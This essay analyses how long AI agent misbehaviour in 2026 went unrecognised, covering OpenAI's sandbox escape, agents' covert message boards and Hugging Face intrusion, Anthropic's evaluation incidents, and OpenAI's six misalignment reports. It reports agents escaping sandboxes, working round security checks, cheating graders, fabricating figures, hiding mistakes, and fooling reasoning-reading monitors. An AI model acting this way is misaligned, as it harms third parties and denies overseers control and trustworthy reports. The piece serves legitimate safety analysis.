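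In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins immediately. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* recounts that the instruction became public and people speculated about it for days before the company explained it.

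Nobody was hurt, but finding the cause took about four months from the first measurement, and the next model had the same habit anyway. The flaw was also unusually easy to investigate, because a computer can count the word "goblin". A reward might just as easily make a model slightly too confident about medicine. That habit could spread from one model to the next in the same way, and investigators couldn't find it by searching for a single word.

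### What makes a flaw quick or slow to appear

Public use seems to expose a flaw within days when a user can recognise it in a single answer and has a reason to complain. Praise for a soggy cereal cafe met both conditions. The more a flaw depends on a pattern across many answers, the longer it takes to notice, because each user sees only a few answers and each looks harmless on its own. It took months to trace the goblins, and about as long to recognise how ChatGPT's encouragement affected vulnerable people over long conversations. AI judges could shorten this delay considerably because they can read far more conversations than people can.

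Chat logs don't show what happens after a conversation ends. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* quotes Binghamton University researchers, who point out that when a chatbot's health advice causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform". A patient who reacts badly to a drug will often see a doctor who can report it, but someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never mention the chatbot to anyone.

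This leaves the company holding most of the evidence and deciding what to look for in it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations through its privacy-preserving tools. The pilot is small, but outsiders may suspect problems that the company's own staff don't. They are most needed for flaws that please users and leave them believing something false, because public use alone may never reveal those.

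Ordinary conversation also can't expose flaws that conversation alone doesn't trigger. A chatbot that only writes answers never has to decide whether to use a password it has come across, so no number of chat records would include a case where it decided badly.

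## What AI agents did in 2026 and how long it went unrecognised

AI agents face such decisions because they run programs, open accounts and send files. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when it let some of its staff use a model that could work on a single problem for a very long time. About two months earlier, it had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry.

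In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only on Slack, an office chat program. The benchmark's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, a closed environment, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a way out and found one. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

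On another task, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI's tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. By the time of the post, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

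OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited, closely watched use and be ready to stop. This case supports the optimists' premises, because ordinary use exposed a flaw that testing had missed, the harm was slight, and the company could act on what it saw. But the blogger thezvi pointed out that the models were mostly escaping to deliver finished work, which is hard to overlook. If a model escaped for some other reason, OpenAI might not find out.

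### Ten weeks at OpenAI

On the day it published this defence, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It disclosed this on 21 July. In a later technical report, OpenAI dated the events in enough detail to show at which steps detection failed.

On 20 April, agents first wrote a file of their own to an internal service that supplied them with software packages. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. Agents in separate runs found such notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other instances of agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.

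On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

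The next day, agents were on the internet again and had started a new message board. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the following day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders back to the test, and on 20 July they and Hugging Face found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

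The failure occurred many times and appeared in the records, and at least two groups noticed it before any outsider came to harm, but nobody understood how serious it was. According to OpenAI, even after the breakdown in July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, so the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, which was plenty of time to stop a test.

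On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the service that the agents had misused. It then restarted the test with agents just as inclined to misuse it. The engineer who gave Alice's assistant an updated list of restaurants made a similar repair.

OpenAI's training records also contained warnings. When the company reviewed millions of them, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common during the training that led to the main model behind the intrusion. Some of the probing attempts had earned rewards, which would have reinforced them. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had used them mostly on internal coding work and not on research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

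The company also traced the agents' behaviour to tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one outside it.

### What Anthropic found in its old records

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers knew to check whether a model in a supposedly sealed security test had reached the internet and attacked somebody. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July and had found three such incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

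In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was installed on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped only when it recognised that the company was real.

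Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to four months and took about a day to find once someone knew what to look for.

That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an unrelated third party's system and read one person's private information.

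Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts. That average is reassuring about the company's work as a whole, but it greatly understates the risk in security tests, because all seven runs came from tests built by the same partner. In the first review, which covered only runs where Claude might have had internet access, the rate was about one in 23,500. The large search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it wasn't designed to find harm a model did without going online.

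### From an operational failure to misalignment

At first, Anthropic didn't think it had found much misalignment. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. Anthropic changed its mind within six weeks.

The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5, piece by piece, the evidence that the model had seen during its attack. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the target was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of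 the time with or without these signs. It reliably abandoned that route only when they told it outright that it was on the public internet.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It also found that the model was reckless, or willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Audits before release had not shown that Mythos 5 had either problem to this degree. Anthropic doesn't consider these a new kind of failure, though, because it had reported milder versions in other models. One of them called price-fixing unethical, then talked itself into doing it in a simulated business.

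During training, too, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about one episode in 4,000 on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents.

Anthropic probably made things worse by leaving out training exercises meant to teach Mythos 5 appropriate limits. It had trained one version with these extra exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so it could have been chance. Employees also found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake.

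Anthropic also checked whether a newer monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the incidents. It would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Haralambiev's "Fanatic", which justified its own hostility, raised a similar problem. Developers may be more likely to catch such a model if they use at least one monitor that isn't given its reasoning.

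In July, Mythos 5 also misbehaved in the UK AISI test that Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and says that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty sandbox can't explain this case.

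### Six reports and a German wiki

On 16 September, OpenAI promised in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* to publish such cases faster, and it released six reports from the previous six months. Two of them concerned the summaries that a model writes to itself to continue a long task. An unreleased model had added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries, including one to ignore messages from its developer. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the model's summaries had included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored in the training of Sol and 0.27% in the training of GPT-6 Astra.

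In a third case, a model looking for earnings figures found someone else's access key online and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up. Another model had correctly answered a question about lakes but had no web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet to cite. A group of agents that couldn't share a spreadsheet with each other put it on a public website. The remaining report was about agents using the internal package service as a message board, so it overlaps with the Hugging Face case.

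Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists 25 May as the day OpenAI discovered at least three of the six cases. The access key case was ten days old by then. The upload about lakes seems to have been about seven months old, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* places it in October 2025. OpenAI most likely found cases of such different ages on the same day because someone had started a systematic search.

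Eight weeks after defending iterative deployment, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. TheWrap quoted the statement in *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

A group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, had exposed another case shortly before, on 4 September. Its report concerned a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents. The agents had used the wiki as a private message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, which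 suggests that someone there already knew about it.

### How long recognition took

The table leaves out cases that lack a reliable date for either the first occurrence or the discovery. The time given for the message board ends on the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, although one team had seen the board after two weeks.

| Case | First occurrence | Recognition | Detection lag | Finder |
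|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI identified its agents |
| Access key used without permission | 15 May 2026 | 25 May | 10 days | OpenAI |
| Unrelated instructions in summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August | 22 days | OpenAI |
| UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 | July 2026 | By 4 August | Under 5 weeks | UK AISI |
| Message board at OpenAI | 12 May 2026 | 20 July | 10 weeks | OpenAI, after a security alert |
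| Posts on the German wiki | At least two months before the report | 4 September 2026, publicly | At least 2 months | Outside researchers |
| First three Claude incidents | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| File about lakes uploaded for citation | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | About 7 months | OpenAI |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | About 7 months | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR |

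Five of the nine lags are two months or longer. ChatGPT's flattery took about three days to detect, because millions of people saw it and many disliked it. But most of these agents had no user waiting for an answer, so nobody was in a position to complain. People recognised the behaviour quickly when a victim noticed something or testers were watching their own experiment. Otherwise, it usually went unrecognised until somebody searched the records.

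Developers have caught some flaws much sooner. While training Claude Mythos Preview in February, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training and restarted from a point before the model had learned these habits. The table probably underrepresents such cases, since a flaw that developers remove during training seldom becomes an incident.

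### Which of these models were hiding something

Most of the cases look non-deceptive. The long-running model told its user what it was doing. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Opus 4.6 made its difficulties plain by trying eight times to give up. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's summary of its own investigation (2026), describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, but the agents discussed those actions freely on a message board that OpenAI could read.

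The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive the software that graded their work. Some attempted to erase or alter their records so that it wouldn't detect their cheating. They wrote about this explicitly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence of similar attempts to deceive human reviewers. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

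GPT-5.6 Sol's notes come closest to strategic concealment, since they were instructions to hide something from a person. But the model was hiding a mistake or a made-up number, and it wrote the notes in plain words in summaries that OpenAI was monitoring. The notes seem more like the Opus models' false reports of finished work than like a plan to protect a secret goal.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It admitted that it might be causing real harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting its internal activity also gave weak signs of doubts it didn't express. Anthropic doesn't consider either result decisive. The model's belief that it was in a test seems to have made its behaviour worse, which again counts against strategic concealment.

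### Whether anyone lacked the idea

In every case, developers already knew that a model might cheat or overstep its limits when it couldn't complete a task. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way, a long-standing problem that it has studied for a decade. Anthropic had previously described both biased reasoning and recklessness.

Anthropic's testers did lack a specific hypothesis. They had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. After the incidents, they built one with a simulated internet and ran it 150 times with Mythos 5. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. At that rate, there is a 97% chance that at least one of two runs would include such an action.

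These results call for some caution, because the AI that ran the exercises actively tried to provoke bad behaviour and the model correctly thought they were simulated. Even so, the contrast with the earlier audits is strong evidence for the critics' claim that testers can miss an easily triggered flaw if they haven't thought of the right situation. However, the situation they missed wasn't very unusual. Impossible tasks also led to the trouble at OpenAI, and a missing source or a broken way of sharing files set off several of its other cases. A tester who took seriously the idea that a model may cheat when it is stuck could have listed ways to get it stuck. Both companies now include impossible tasks in their testing or training.

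Most often, developers weren't paying enough attention. Anthropic had put a great deal of work into monitoring its internal coding agents, but it wrote that "What this work missed was evaluations". It usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Both companies watched agents more closely at work than in tests, presumably because a test with a fictional target didn't seem dangerous. Anthropic admits that such a test may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. In Christiano's terms, both companies underestimated ρ, the most damage that a single decision could do.

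Sometimes people paid attention and drew the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged some faulty training environments, which can teach a model to cheat, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the message board and let the test continue. Both groups had the failure in front of them, so they needed a rule for when to stop rather than help imagining what could go wrong.

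The message board may be the best example of a failure that apparently nobody had foreseen. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they extended the habit to whatever shared space they could find. A team noticed this within two weeks, which supports the optimists' view that people can recognise a strange failure when they see it. But OpenAI didn't understand what it meant until eight weeks later, after an attack on another company.

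### Safeguards that were switched off, and cases that nobody has found

These cases are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent will attack a stranger, because nearly all of them arose in training or testing, many with safeguards off. Developers remove some protections in security tests to measure everything a model can do. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

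Released agents can still do harm. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent in July. OpenAI had already warned of the risk. Users can notice a missing database without already suspecting a flaw in the model, but only after the flaw has caused the loss.

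The harm in the other cases was real but limited. Hugging Face lost private code and credentials and had to secure its systems. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at the company it attacked. Nobody appears to have been physically injured, and the companies could repair much of the damage. Anthropic calls that summer's incidents "valuable warning shots", which is reasonable if developers act on them, and there are some early signs that they have. In the exercise where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Those rates are still high, and Anthropic had based the exercise on failures it already knew about.

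The table is also incomplete. Companies decide what to publish, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports OpenAI's warning that its reports don't indicate how often its models misbehave. Typical lags are probably longer than those in the table, because it can't include incidents that nobody has recognised yet.

There are good reasons to think such incidents exist. Two of Anthropic's victims didn't know that anyone had broken in, and the company's first search missed a case that was already six months old. Soon after the report on the German wiki, its authors added ten more websites that agents had used to communicate. A later article in Fortune (2026) quotes one of them as saying that the activity had begun earlier and continued longer than the group first thought. By then, volunteers were searching too, and according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek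 on the open web* (2026), they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, and many remain unconfirmed. The volunteers could read the agents' posts but usually couldn't tell which company was running the agents.
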